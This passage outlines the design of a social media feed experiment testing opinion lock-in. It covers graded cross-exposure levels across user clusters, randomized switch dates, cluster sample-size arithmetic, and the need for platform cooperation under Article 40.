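Follow lists could produce a similar lasting effect, as they did on X. The platform should therefore keep its account suggestions the same throughout and check in the final phase whether cross-exposure returns to its old level. If exposure returns but opinions do not, lock-in is the more likely explanation. The researchers must define the communities by the links that existed at the start, because if they used current opinion, there would be no "other side" once everyone agreed.

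Little change in the middle phase would be ambiguous, because the new ranking might fall short of the threshold. Different clusters should therefore receive different levels of cross-exposure, such as 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. A threshold would appear as a sudden jump in the amount of change between two levels. Some clusters should keep the usual ranking throughout, and the others should switch on randomly chosen dates, so that the effects of an election or scandal aren't mistaken for effects of the feed.

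Such a test needs far more users than an ordinary experiment, because people in a cluster influence one another. N users in clusters of m, with opinions correlated at ρ within each cluster, provide about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent users. With 40 clusters of 10,000 users and a correlation of 0.01, the 400,000 users provide about as much information as 4,000 independent ones. Adding clusters would add much more information than enlarging them.

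The researchers would need private surveys as well as posts, since people may hide an unpopular opinion. Each phase would probably have to last many months, because nobody knows how long one round of opinion updates takes in real life. A minor local question would be safer to test than a national election, since a successful release could eliminate one side's view. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but not control over feeds, so they would need the platform's cooperation to run the test.
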